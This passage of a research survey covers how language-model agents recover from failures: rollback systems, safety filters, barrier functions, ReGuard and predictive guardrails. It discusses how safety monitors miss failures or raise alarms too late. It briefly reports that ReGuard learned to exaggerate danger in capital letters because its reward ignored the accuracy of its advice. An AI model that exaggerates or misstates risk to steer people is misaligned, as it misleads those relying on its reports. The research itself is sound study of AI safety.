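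Zheng and colleagues propose a program, ACRFence, that would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible call. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new call with the log, ignoring details such as reference numbers.

| New call after the restore | What ACRFence would do |
|---|---|
| The same payment again | Return the recorded reply without paying |
| A payment to someone else | Block it until the agent explicitly starts a new branch |
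| A used permission | Warn the agent before it makes the call |

They have not yet built it. The comparison is the hard part, because a user may want to pay Bob $500 twice, and an attacker may try to make a repeated payment look new.

### When the newest checkpoint is the wrong one

Restoring the newest checkpoint preserves the most work, but that work may be faulty. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that edits a document. Checkpoint A contains an approved version. The agent then saves an experimental edit as checkpoint B, which fails a required check. When a later tool call fails, A is the newest checkpoint fit for use.

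A checkpoint may no longer be fit to use if the approval of A expires. Even if A is still valid, the failed call might already have changed something elsewhere. Repeating the call could duplicate that change, so the agent should first investigate or ask for help.

Suppose the system restores B anyway, and the agent later repairs the document. The final version passes and the restored file matched B exactly, but neither fact shows that the agent resumed from a version it was not supposed to use. The paper demonstrates this with four scripted cases and 20 paired tests on files. It argues for scoring the recovery decision separately from the result, because a correct decision to stop can leave a task unfinished and a wrong decision to continue can end well. The score also has to include cases where the agent should continue, or a system that always stopped would get a perfect score.

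A bad starting point may do little harm if the final check is at least as thorough as the one B failed. The danger is greater when the final check covers less, for example if B failed because it contained a customer's address and the final check covers only the headings. The experiments assume that rules already exist for which checkpoints are fit for use, but an organisation would still have to write them.

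### Returning with a memory of the failed attempt

Restoring the context completely would also erase what the agent has learned from its mistake. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the agent keep a note when it returns to an earlier state. The software saves the context and the workspace files at every decision. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it chooses one of its checkpoints from a list and writes down what it has learned, such as which ideas turned out to be wrong. The software restores the context and the files together and adds the note to the context. It copies earlier tool results from a log instead of running the tools again. It cannot undo effects outside the workspace.

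To test the system, Zhuang and colleagues built MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering assignments adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each assignment has 5 to 12 requirements that the agent does not see, and the full set has 640. Whenever the agent submits its work, a program checks the requirements in order and describes the first one that fails. A run ends when all the requirements pass or the same one fails five times in a row. Every assignment has a known solution that involves no rewinding.

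The table shows the results for GPT-5.4, including versions of AgentRewind with one part removed.

| Version | Assignments completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Restores the files but not the context | 65.9% |
| Restores both but keeps no note | 51.2% |
| Restores the context but not the files | 43.9% |

Two of the partial versions did worse than no rewinding. One did not restore the files, so they still contained changes the agent no longer remembered making. The other left the agent no note, so it could easily make the same mistake again, and the five-failure rule would then end the run.

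One assignment shows what the full version of AgentRewind adds. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a program library for astronomical images and catalogue a folder without changing six deliberately damaged test files in it. A wrong setting made the cataloguing program overwrite these files with valid images. Without rewinding, the agent created new damaged files that differed from the originals, and it met 9 of the 10 requirements. An agent that restarted from the beginning recovered the originals but lost its finished repairs each time, and it met 8 requirements after 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before the cataloguing, kept its repairs, chose the right setting and met all 10 requirements.

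Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 runs that had failed without rewinding and continued each twice from the same point, once without rewinding and once with this single extra action. Without rewinding, 8 per cent succeeded, compared with 30 per cent with it.

MettleBench probably favours rewinding, since many of its tasks involve operations that the usual tools cannot undo. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers designed, AgentRewind raised the success rate only from 78.7 to 83.1 per cent. Runs had no limit on time or tokens, so the score does not reflect how much of either the extra attempts used. The test program also alerted the agent when something was wrong, but many real tasks provide no such signal.

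*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, Rollback-Induced Reflection, in which a reviewer using the same model as the agent decides whether to return to an earlier checkpoint. The reviewer examines the run whenever the agent asks, and otherwise every four to eight steps, sooner if the last review found cause for concern. If it decides on a rollback, the system first looks for the stretch of the run where the failure arose. It then picks the latest checkpoint in that stretch at which the obstacle is absent, to preserve as much good work as possible.

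The method also controls what the agent may remember. The agent's memory has four fields: the goal, knowledge about the surroundings, milestones from earlier attempts and the reason the last attempt failed. It leaves out the agent's current situation. Suppose an agent in a simulated house found a key in a drawer, took it and later got stuck. After the rollback, "the key was in the drawer" is still useful, but "I have the key" is false. A free-form note could keep both statements.

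Yu and colleagues tested the method on household tasks, simulated science experiments and questions that require tools. The table shows average success rates across the three benchmarks. GA-Rollback is an earlier rollback method.

| Model | No explicit recovery | GA-Rollback | Rollback-Induced Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 39.2% | 41.0% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9% | 47.7% | 69.4% |
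| Qwen3.8 27B | 71.9% | 70.0% | 76.5% |

On the science experiments, GA-Rollback rolled back about three times per task and the new method about once. With DeepSeek-V3, the success rate on these experiments was 69.4 per cent with rollback alone, 70.5 per cent with the memory alone, and 76.8 per cent with both.

Yu and colleagues also prove that a system that can return to any earlier checkpoint can do at least as well as one with fewer choices, if it chooses optimally. But real agents do not choose optimally, and GA-Rollback made two of the three models less successful.

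### Finding the way back without a checkpoint

Agents that operate ordinary desktop programs with a mouse and keyboard often have no checkpoint to restore, so they have to return to an earlier state themselves, for instance by using an undo command or closing a window. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured how well they do this.

A matching screen does not prove that an agent has got back, because a hidden settings file may have changed. Bang and colleagues therefore judge a recovered state by its future. It matches the earlier state if the same later actions lead to the same outcome. Their test works as follows:

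1. Record a successful run and replay its actions several times, keeping it only if every replay succeeds.
2. Replay the run up to an intermediate step, then lead it off course.
3. Give the agent up to 1, 3 or 10 actions to return to that step.
4. Replay the rest of the original actions and check whether the task succeeds. Also compare the recovered screen with the original.

Agents that carried on with the task rarely went back. EvoCUA 32B, an open model trained to use computers, did so in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. When researchers told the agents to restore a particular earlier screen, the recovery rate rose by 17.9 percentage points on average. The models therefore have some ability to go back but seldom use it unprompted. The gains were smallest for open models specially trained in computer use. Bang and colleagues suggest that training examples which only move forward may have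 weakened these models' ability to recover. This fits Li and Goyal's finding that models can learn poor recovery from solutions that are all correct.

An agent that returns only approximately to an earlier state may be misled by the remaining difference. One agent had to align the text on a slide. After its return, the mouse pointer was resting on the alignment button, and the agent clicked it without first selecting the text. Another tried to scroll through a font menu that was now hidden behind a terminal window.

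The benefit for whole tasks is still uncertain. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the success rate with an added recovery step rose from 70.3 to 71.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 38.8 to 41.6 per cent for Qwen3.5 9B. It fell from 54.9 to 51.6 per cent for EvoCUA 32B and from 17.3 to 15.7 per cent for UI-TARS 1.5 7B. Each figure averages only two runs, and the variation between runs was about as large as these differences.

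### Repairs that a language cannot express

Some agents change their own prompts, tools and settings while they work. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) requires every such change to come with two small programs. The first runs before the change and records what an undo will need, and the second performs the undo. For example, if an agent raises a time limit from 30 to 60 seconds, the first program must save the 30 because the change overwrites it. If there was no time limit before, the undo must delete the entry instead. A change passes only if its undo works from many different starting states.

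Across 600 tasks, a language model produced 197 changes that improved the agent but failed this test. Sah and colleagues then compared two languages for writing the recording and undo programs. The basic one covers settings, prompts, the tool list and request routing. The extended one also covers files, network connections, event listeners and the order of processing steps, and can combine several repairs in sequence. A search program with access to the full earlier state found a working undo for 48 of the 197 changes using the basic language and 191 using the extended one.

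When asked to try again in the basic language, the language model repaired none of the 197. Of the 48 that this language could handle, the model repaired 38 when given detailed feedback about what still differed after the undo, and none without it. Of the 143 that needed the extended language, the model repaired 142 once it could use that language, even without the detailed feedback. Better feedback helps when the model lacks information about what is wrong, but it cannot help the model write a repair that the language cannot express.

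The remaining six changes may still be reversible, since Sah and colleagues attribute these failures to shortcuts in their search program. The test covers only the agent's own configuration, so an undo that passes it would not recall an email the agent sent while the change was in effect.

### A proposed law of recovery

Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, propose a formula that predicts how much an agent loses by recovering poorly from failed tool calls. It uses an *efficiency score*, which is high if the agent often succeeds at low cost:

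ES = success rate / (1 + 0.5 × C)

C is the number of tokens used, as a share of the highest number observed. *Expected Recovery Regret* (ERR) compares the agent's policy with the best possible one:

ERR = expected loss of the agent's policy − expected loss of the best policy

The loss adds up the failures and costs of each step, with each step counting 10 per cent less than the one before. The proposed law is

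ERR ≈ (1 − ES)/(1 − 0.9) = 10 × (1 − ES).

Vuddanti and Chittiprolu measure regret against the best policy they tested, since nobody knows the best possible one. That policy's observed regret must be zero, because the formula subtracts its loss from itself. The law would then hold only if the policy's efficiency score were 1, which means succeeding every time at no cost. Their best policy, FORTIFY, scored 0.814, yet they report an observed regret of 1.87 for it, almost exactly the predicted 1.86.

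The last column below recalculates the regret with FORTIFY as the reference, by subtracting 1.87 from each reported value.

| Policy | ES | Predicted regret | Reported regret | Regret relative to FORTIFY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 0.312 | 6.88 | 7.17 | 5.30 |
| ToolBench | 0.504 | 4.96 | 5.02 | 3.15 |
| ToolReflect | 0.577 | 4.23 | 4.31 | 2.44 |
| CRITIC | 0.661 | 3.39 | 3.45 | 1.58 |
| FORTIFY | 0.814 | 1.86 | 1.87 | 0 |

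Measured this way, every prediction is too high by 1.6 to 1.9. Using a better policy from outside the table as the reference would not solve the problem, because that policy's own regret would have to be zero. The reported numbers would make sense if the reference were an imaginary policy with no loss, but this contradicts the paper's definition. With that reference, regret would equal the loss, and the law would relate two summaries of the same failures and costs.

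The derivation does not settle the matter either, because it assumes that the loss is proportional to 1 − ES and absorbs an unknown constant needed to predict the size of the regret. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu acknowledge that the shared reference may explain part of the close fit, and that they have not tried a much stronger or weaker one. Changing the reference would shift every observed regret by the same amount but leave the predictions nearly unchanged, so the law could not fit the regrets under both references.

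The differences between policies do fit the formula, because the reference cancels out. ToolBench's regret exceeds FORTIFY's by 3.15, and the formula predicts 3.10. So the efficiency score may be useful for comparing recovery methods on the same tasks.

Regret does not measure whether recovery is possible. Suppose an agent has deleted the only copy of a file it needs, so every policy fails. If they all fail at the same cost, the regret is zero, even relative to the best possible policy. The efficiency score is also zero, so the law predicts a regret of 10.

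## Safety filters and recovery policies for language-model agents

Rollback and compensation begin after an agent has acted. A *safety filter* works earlier, by checking each action that a policy proposes and replacing it if it would leave no safe continuation. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, describe its three parts:

- a *monitor*, which judges whether a proposed action preserves safety
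- a *fallback policy*, which supplies an action that does
- a *switching rule*, which determines when the fallback policy takes over

The filter keeps a system safe forever if the fallback policy could do so from the starting state and the filter replaces every action that fails the monitor's test with one that passes.

### The safety value

The monitor needs a measure of how much room is left. Let l(x) be the *margin* of state x, meaning its distance from failure, which becomes negative once the system has failed. For the car braking towards a wall, the margin is the distance to the wall. The *safety value* is the best achievable worst margin:

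V(x₀) = max over all courses of action of [the minimum of l(xₜ) over all t ≥ 0]

At 20 metres per second and 30 metres from the wall, the driver can at best brake fully and stop 5 metres short, so V is 5. At the same speed and 24 metres away, V is −1, because the car needs 25 metres to stop. For this car, V is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, v²/16.

The value of a state follows from the values of the states that the system can reach next. This relation is the *Bellman equation*:

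V(x) = min{ l(x), max over actions u of V(f(x, u)) }

The worst margin from now on is either the present one or a later one, and the controller can influence only the later ones. The value of a state is this minimum, so a large gain can't outweigh a failure the way it can in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the value is a sum of rewards.

The states with V ≥ 0 are exactly the viability kernel. If V is at least zero, some course of action never lets the margin become negative, so the system stays in the constraint set for ever. If V is negative, every course leads to failure at some point. (With infinitely many possible courses, a best one may not exist, so the theory again needs technical conditions.)

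The simplest switching rule accepts an action if the next state has a value of at least zero, and otherwise takes the action that leads to the state with the highest value. Suppose the driver wants to coast for a second at 20 metres per second. From 46 metres, the car would end up 26 metres from the wall with a value of 1, so the filter allows it. From 40 metres, the value would fall to −5, so the filter brakes, even though the car wouldn't crash during that second of coasting.

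### Control barrier functions

Computing the safety value exactly means solving the Bellman equation for every state. A *control barrier function* is cheaper because it only has to satisfy an inequality. It is a function h that is negative wherever the system has failed and that meets the following condition in every state where h is at least zero:

some action u gives h(f(x, u)) ≥ β(h(x))

Here β is an increasing function with β(0) = 0. For example, if β(h) = h/2, the system may use at most half of its remaining margin in one step, so h never becomes negative, however many steps it takes.

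The condition is sufficient for safety, but a state that fails it may still be viable. For the car, h could be the distance minus v²/8, the safety value of a car with half the braking power. This function is easy to check, but it requires 50 metres at 20 metres per second, when 25 are enough. As Wang and colleagues note, there is no general method for finding barrier functions, and limits on the controls, such as the strength of the brakes, make them harder to design. Once engineers have a barrier function, the filter can look for the action that satisfies the condition and is closest to the proposed one. For many vehicles, a computer can solve this problem in real time.

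Such a filter also intervenes more smoothly than one that switches only at the edge of the kernel, which may swing back and forth between the two policies. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) points out that the safety value meets the barrier condition in discrete time because, by the Bellman equation, some action always keeps the value from falling. Engineers can therefore combine the exact kernel with gradual intervention. At 45 metres and 20 metres per second, the car's safety value is 20. The simple switching rule would let the car coast for a second, which would reduce the value to zero, and only full braking could then prevent a crash. If the car may lose at most half its value per second, the filter brakes at once, at about 3.6 metres per second squared.

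### When a penalty for failure is enough

Instead of adding a filter, developers can train the policy itself to avoid failure by subtracting a penalty p from its score when it fails. Massiani and colleagues' proof that a finite penalty suffices requires a limit T on the number of steps that a doomed system can survive. The limit matters because learning agents usually discount the future. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, a penalty that arrives after T steps counts as only pγᵀ. It must still be large enough to make every step out of the kernel unattractive. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, their formula shows that any penalty above this threshold is enough:

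p* = [(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + 1/γ] / γᵀ

The first term in the brackets is the most reward the agent could collect before failing. The second accounts for the reward it might gain from the step that causes the failure.

| Longest time to failure (T) | Sufficient penalty, γ = 0.9 | Sufficient penalty, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 23 | 13 |
| 50 steps | about 2,100 | 68 |
| 100 steps | about 418,000 | 177 |

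A short-sighted agent therefore needs a very large penalty if failure comes long after the mistake that caused it, and such penalties can disrupt training in practice.

The result does not extend to rules that tolerate some risk. In an example from Massiani and colleagues, an agent can choose a safe action with no reward or a risky one that earns a reward of 1 and then leads to failure. The rule allows the risky action 10 per cent of the time. The best policy always takes the risky action if the penalty for failure is below a threshold, and never takes it if the penalty is above. At the threshold, both actions are worth the same, so a policy that always fails scores as well as one that obeys the rule.

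Policies that deliberately keep some randomness give every action some probability, including unviable ones. For these policies, *Viability of Future Actions* proves that a large enough penalty can push the total probability of unviable actions below any chosen positive limit. This is the closer analogy for language models that sample their tokens. The remaining risk still accumulates over a long run.

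### ReGuard

The usual safety value requires a numerical state, such as speed and distance, but a language-model agent reads text descriptions. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) presents ReGuard, a safety filter that works from text. Its *latent state* z is a language model's internal encoding of what the agent has recently observed and done. During training, a simulator supplies the true margin l, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, but after training the filter has only the text.

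ReGuard learns the value Q(z, a) of taking action a in latent state z. If the action leads to the true state s′ and the latent state z′, the target for learning is

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) l(s′) + γ min{ l(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) }

With γ = 1, this would be the Bellman equation for actions, but repeated updates might not converge. Pandya and colleagues set γ to 0.99, which makes the updates converge. Q provides all three parts of the filter. Its sign is the monitor, the action with the highest Q is the fallback, and the switching rule replaces any action whose Q is not positive.

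The filter is a further-trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from 2024. Pandya and colleagues treat the model's score for each possible next token as that token's Q. Reinforcement learning for language models usually includes a term that keeps the text close to the original model's. That term would shift the scores, so a score of zero would no longer mark the border of safety. ReGuard instead chooses only among the tokens that make up the top 90 per cent of the original model's probability. Training took 66 to 150 hours on one graphics card, depending on the task.

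#### Driving

The first test is what Pandya and colleagues call a standard toy problem in control. A simulated car moves at a constant 10 metres per second along a track with two round obstacles. Every half second, the model reads a description of the car's position, its heading and the obstacles, then chooses to steer left, right or straight on. The car fails if it hits an obstacle or leaves the track. Because the car can't stop, Pandya and colleagues added a target, the far end of the track, so the learned region approximates a capture basin. The table shows how well each policy drove by itself.

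| Policy | Reached the end safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that sees the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Trained to copy that filter's choices | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's judgements of safety | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.8% | 76.8% |

ReGuard came within eight percentage points of the filter that sees the true state. The second and fourth rows share a training method and differ only in who judged the actions, so the quality of the feedback accounts for most of the gap between them. The comparison with general models dates from 2025, and GPT-5 had little opportunity to reason, so the comparison is weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 could do on the same track.

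ReGuard's monitor almost never intervened unnecessarily, rejecting only 1 per cent of the actions after which the best recovery policy could still have kept the car safe. But it accepted as safe 44 per cent of the actions after which ReGuard's own fallback policy would fail, so it overestimates how often that policy can recover.

These two results are consistent if a better driver could have recovered from many of those states. A monitor that marks the border of the true kernel is right for a perfect fallback policy but too permissive for a weaker one. The relevant border for a filter in use is where its own fallback policy can no longer recover.

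#### Why a monitor of immediate failure is too late

Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard to protect three Llama models of different sizes, without retraining it for each. They compared it with LlamaGuard, a classifier for unsafe text, which they had retrained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. All three models succeeded most often with ReGuard. With LlamaGuard, they succeeded no more often than they did without protection.

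Suppose an agent is driving a car straight towards a long wall. The car's turning radius is 12 metres, so it must start to turn at least 12 metres from the wall. At 13 metres, the agent goes straight on for half a second, which covers 5 metres. A monitor that checks only for immediate failure permits this because the car doesn't crash. But the car is now 8 metres from the wall and can no longer avoid it. The monitor permits another 5 metres and raises the alarm only at 3 metres. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) distinguishes *instantaneous* from *persistent* safety for this reason. Only persistent safety requires that a safe action will always remain available.

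A fallback policy needs a monitor that raises the alarm while the policy can still help, so improving the policy alone is not enough. The policy trained to copy the true-state filter succeeded in 81.9 per cent of runs when it drove the whole way, but it brought no substantial improvement when it took over only after LlamaGuard's alarm.

#### When refusal causes the failure

LlamaGuard nevertheless had the lowest failure rate in this test. It has no fallback policy, so an alarm ended the simulation. A run that ended before the crash did not count as a failure, even though a real car would have kept moving.

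A chatbot asked for bomb-making instructions can safely refuse, because the world is no worse if it writes nothing, but refusal is not a safe default for an agent in the middle of a process that continues without it. If an agent driving a car refuses to act, the car stays on its course, so a safety filter has to check refusal like any other action.

Some guardrails for software agents now do more than refuse. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) describes TRIAD, which can instruct the agent to remove the harmful part of its plan and continue with the legitimate task. It cut the average success rate of attacks on the agents to 10.4 per cent. The agent still has to find the new plan itself, so TRIAD provides advice rather than a tested fallback policy.

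#### Shopping

In the second test, an agent must bring an online shopping cart under a budget of $50. It can remove at most five items before checkout. The cart starts over budget, so only the total at the end counts, and the state has to include the number of removals left.

Suppose the cart holds ten items that cost $60, $40, $30, $25, $20, $16, $14, $10, $5 and $3, a total of $223. The best plan removes the five most expensive items and leaves $48. The safety value is the budget minus the lowest total that the agent can still reach:

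V = 50 − (current total − the sum of the r most expensive items left), where r is the number of removals left

| First item removed | Total now | Lowest total possible at checkout | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $163 | $48 | 2 |
| $20 | $203 | $48 | 2 |
| $16 | $207 | $52 | −2 |
| $3 | $220 | $65 | −15 |

Every first step lowers the total but leaves it far above $50, so the total alone does not show which steps are fatal. Removing the $3 item is fatal because it uses up a removal that the agent needed for something expensive.

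Llama 3.1 8B made this kind of mistake in the run that Pandya and colleagues illustrate. It ran out of removals while expensive items remained. ReGuard and GPT-4o both removed the right five items, though GPT-4o started with the most expensive. The order makes no difference if all five removals go through, but GPT-4o's order would leave a lower total if something interrupted the agent.

ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts. The untrained Llama 3.2 1B, on which ReGuard is based, succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few for firm conclusions, since seven successes are compatible with a true success rate from 47 to almost 100 per cent. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, needed no special training, which suggests that general models can find good recovery policies for familiar tasks by themselves.

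#### Advice to a driver

In the third test, ReGuard can only advise a simulated driver, played by Llama 3.1 8B. One version of the driver has no special instructions. The other follows advice only if it sounds very urgent and otherwise does something different. ReGuard gets the safe direction from the true-state filter, so the test measures how well it can persuade the driver rather than whether it can find that direction itself.

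| Driver | Alone | With ReGuard's advice when needed | Steps with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 44.9% | 64.2% | 62.1% |
| Responds only to urgency | 26.4% | 41.6% | 72.4% |

The middle columns show the percentage of runs that ended safely. When ReGuard and the untrained Llama 3.2 1B each gave advice at every step, ReGuard did slightly better with the first driver (84.9 against 82.4 per cent) and better by a wider margin with the second (53.3 against 42.9 per cent).

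ReGuard learned to write warnings in capital letters for the second driver. Its training rewarded the car's safety, not the accuracy of the advice, so it was not penalized for exaggerating the danger. People may stop listening to constant urgent warnings, but this simulated driver could not learn to ignore them.

### Agents without a simulator

ReGuard learned from hundreds of thousands of simulated steps in which mistakes caused no real harm. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks for agents have no reliable simulator. For example, the consequences of an email to a client may depend on people whom nobody can simulate well.

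One substitute is to ask a language model what will happen. In November 2026, *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues) tested this with newer models. Before each action, a second copy of the agent's model predicted the consequences. If it predicted a violation of the safety rules, the software blocked the action and asked the agent for another. The agents worked on office tasks, scored from 0 to 100, and on simulated household tasks. Each table cell shows the result without the compulsory check, then with it.

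| Model | Office: safety | Office: completion | Household: confirmed safe successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The check made all four models safer in the office tasks but only Gemini safer in the household tasks. It also increased token use about sixfold in the office tasks and threefold in the household tasks. When the models could choose whether to ask for a prediction, GPT-5.6 Terra never asked for one in the household tasks.

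Zhao and colleagues then looked for the cause of the gains by altering the predictions for Qwen3.5 27B in the office tasks. When they inverted the predictions, the completion score fell to 13.7, and the safety score rose to 90.1 because an agent that can hardly do anything breaks few rules.

They also replaced the predictions with the actual result of running each action in a copy of the environment. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions, and violations still occurred later in the runs. This fits the example of the car and the wall, where knowing the next step accurately was not enough. The language models' predictions did not solve this problem, because they missed many more violations when predicting several steps ahead.

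Other systems learn from records of past runs. *DreamGuard* (2026) trains a small model to follow an agent's whole run and predict how its risk will develop. Each check takes 25 milliseconds. It reports a better balance of safety and usefulness than the other guardrails in its tests. *SafetyDrift* (2026) classifies the agent's situation by what data it has seen, what abilities it has used and whether its actions can be reversed. It then calculates the chance of an eventual violation from how often agents move between these situations. It found sharp points of no return in some kinds of task and none in others. These are estimates of policy-relative recoverability, so a good fallback policy might still have rescued some of the runs.

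### Changing rules and missing information

A learned safety value applies only to the definition of failure used in training. Pandya and colleagues list this as a limitation because users may want different rules. Robotics researchers have begun to address it. *AnySafe* (2025) lets an operator specify, while the robot is in use, which situation to avoid, and treats latent states similar to that situation as failures. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) aims for filters that take their rules from language.

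The latent state must also contain the facts on which safety depends. In ReGuard's driving test, the text supplied these facts by giving the distance and direction of every obstacle. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) showed that a filter can fail when such a fact is missing. A robot arm had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before the wax exceeded 72 °C. A filter trained with an ordinary camera and a thermal camera lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials. A filter with only the ordinary camera failed in 85 per cent of trials because it couldn't detect the temperature.

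In a second experiment, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. A spill was easy to see once it had happened, but the camera could not show beforehand whether the bottle was full. With the camera alone, the system rated a spill as unlikely before more than half of the movements that caused one. With an added touch sensor, it made this mistake only once.

A standard accuracy score could have hidden the problem with the wax. A classifier using ordinary images was right about whether the wax was overheating 87 per cent of the time, mostly because the wax was usually not overheating. Kim and colleagues estimated that these images contained only 22 per cent of the information needed to tell, compared with 80 per cent for thermal images. Text agents face a similar problem when, for example, a file listing looks the same whether or not a backup exists elsewhere.

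*When World Models Lie* (2026) addresses another source of error, a learned world model that predicts the wrong future. A negative safety value then means only that the system is bound to fail in the predicted world.

### Barrier functions for text

Barrier functions come with a mathematical guarantee, so several researchers have tried to apply them to language models. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada, 2025) gives the most general result. A language model represents each token as a vector and adjusts these vectors in a series of layers. The final vector of the last token determines what the model writes next. Silvestre and colleagues treat the passage through the layers as time and the vectors as the state. They put one extra token in front of the prompt and assume that a controller can steer its vector freely as it passes through the layers.

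The extra token affects the last one through *attention*, the mechanism by which tokens influence each other. Silvestre and colleagues prove that, for almost every choice of the model's internal weights, the controller can use this influence to push the last token in any direction. The push first changes how fast the token's toxicity score rises or falls, and only then the score itself, as a car's brake changes its speed before its position. The score therefore gives a *second-order* barrier function. Almost any smooth score works, as long as it is never completely flat at or beyond the border of the safe region.

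The proof covers so many functions because it sets no limit on the steering. A car with unlimited brakes could stop at any distance from the wall, so every car that had not yet crashed would be viable. Unlimited steering likewise removes the doomed region, which is the main difficulty that viability theory addresses. A real model has a limited number of layers, and a strong push may produce nonsense, as some of BRT-Align's corrections did. The proof also treats the layers as continuous and assumes that the state starts in the safe region. Each new token begins another pass through the layers, so a controller would have to ensure a safe start every time. Silvestre and colleagues leave the design of the controller to others and report no experiments.

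A second problem, which even a perfect controller would not fix, is that the score may not measure harm. Being a barrier function shows only that a controller can keep the score within its limit, and a smooth score for how much a text resembles a recipe would meet the same conditions as a score for toxicity. Anyone can check the car's distance to the wall independently, but the only measure of a text's harm is a classifier, so a harmful text that the classifier rates as harmless satisfies the guarantee.

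*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) states that its guarantees hold only if the learned barriers capture the intended safety property. The system trains classifiers on a model's internal vectors and, when a vector falls on the unsafe side, calculates a small correction towards the safe side. The method also assumes that the software can move the vector in any direction. In tests on four families of models and ten kinds of attack, it substantially reduced the attacks' success, and its corrections were 58 to 79 times faster than those of the closest earlier method.

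Tran and colleagues give every token the label of the whole answer, as developers do when they train value functions. The classifier can therefore help decide when to steer, but it does not identify the point after which steering can no longer help.

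## Points of no return in robots and medical treatment

A robot simulator can save the position and speed of every object and later restart from that state, so researchers can continue the same half-finished task many times and see how often it still succeeds. Doctors cannot do this with a patient, so they have to infer from old records what another treatment would have achieved.

### Replaying failed robot tasks

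In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) tested whether a robot's policy shows signs of failure while there is still time to act. They used OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model with 7 billion parameters, to control a simulated arm. The model attempted ten tasks from 50 starting positions each, with a limit of 520 steps per run, and succeeded in 51.6 per cent of the 500 runs. Success ranged from 12 per cent for putting two moka pots on a stove to 80 per cent for putting a book in a caddy.

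Rogers and colleagues restored saved states at a total of 838 points in 51 of the failed runs and let OpenVLA continue four times from each, with the steps it had left. They had it sample its movements, because always picking the most probable one, as it did in the original runs, would have reproduced the same failure. They defined the point of no return as the earliest tested point from which the estimated success rate stays at or below 10 per cent. With four continuations, this means that all four fail at that point and at every later tested point. By the formula for zero successes, four failures are still compatible with a success rate of up to 53 per cent. The failures at later points make the estimate firmer, but Rogers and colleagues treat their results as support for qualitative conclusions, not as precise failure times.

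They also trained a simple predictor on OpenVLA's internal state, averaged over the latest 40 steps. To make this state easier to interpret, they split it into 2,048 features, at most 64 of which are active at once. One feature tended to be active when the arm stayed almost still beside an object, and 29 of the 30 runs in which it was strongest ended in failure. The predictor raises an alarm when its estimated probability of failure reaches a threshold twice in a row.

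| Alarm threshold | Failures with an alarm before the point of no return | Successful runs with a false alarm | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 64% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 55% | 25% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 33% | 14% | 70 steps |

The best threshold depends partly on how often the robot fails. If 50 of 100 runs would fail, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 catches 27 or 28 more failures in time and causes 25 more false alarms. If a better robot failed in only 10 of 100 runs and the rates in the table stayed the same, the same change would catch five or six more failures in time and cause 45 more false alarms.

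Sudden jumps in predicted risk were a poor signal because about 83 per cent of them came after the estimated success rate had already fallen to 0.1 or below. A monitor that relies on these jumps will usually be late.

The step limit distorts the measurement near the end of a run. With fewer than 100 steps left, only 0.2 per cent of continuations succeeded, compared with 18 to 23 per cent when 200 remained. Rogers and colleagues therefore excluded points of no return after step 420 when they tested how well the predictor separates failures from successes. Sampling the movements also changes the policy slightly. In one run, sampled movements occasionally shook the arm free when it was stuck against the roof of a microwave. Sampling also made the arm drop carried objects more often.

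Above all, the measured point of no return is specific to OpenVLA, and another controller might have finished the task. *SimPT* (2026) describes a way to test this. When a simulated robot fails, the software restores a state saved at the most advanced stage of the task and has a conventional motion-planning program attempt the rest. If the planner fails, the software tries again from an earlier stage. A success proves that the state was recoverable, even if the robot's own policy would have failed. *FailPoint-X* (2026) compares policies by giving each three attempts from the same restored failures. Shen and colleagues did not run such a test on their two coding agents.

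Returning a robot to an earlier state may not help if it then behaves as before. *Experience-Guided Atomic Corrective Execution for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) compared returning to the end of the previous stage with training the robot on corrective movements. Returning alone brought only limited improvement, because the policy had not learned what to do in the situation where it failed.

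### Learning the viability kernel from experience

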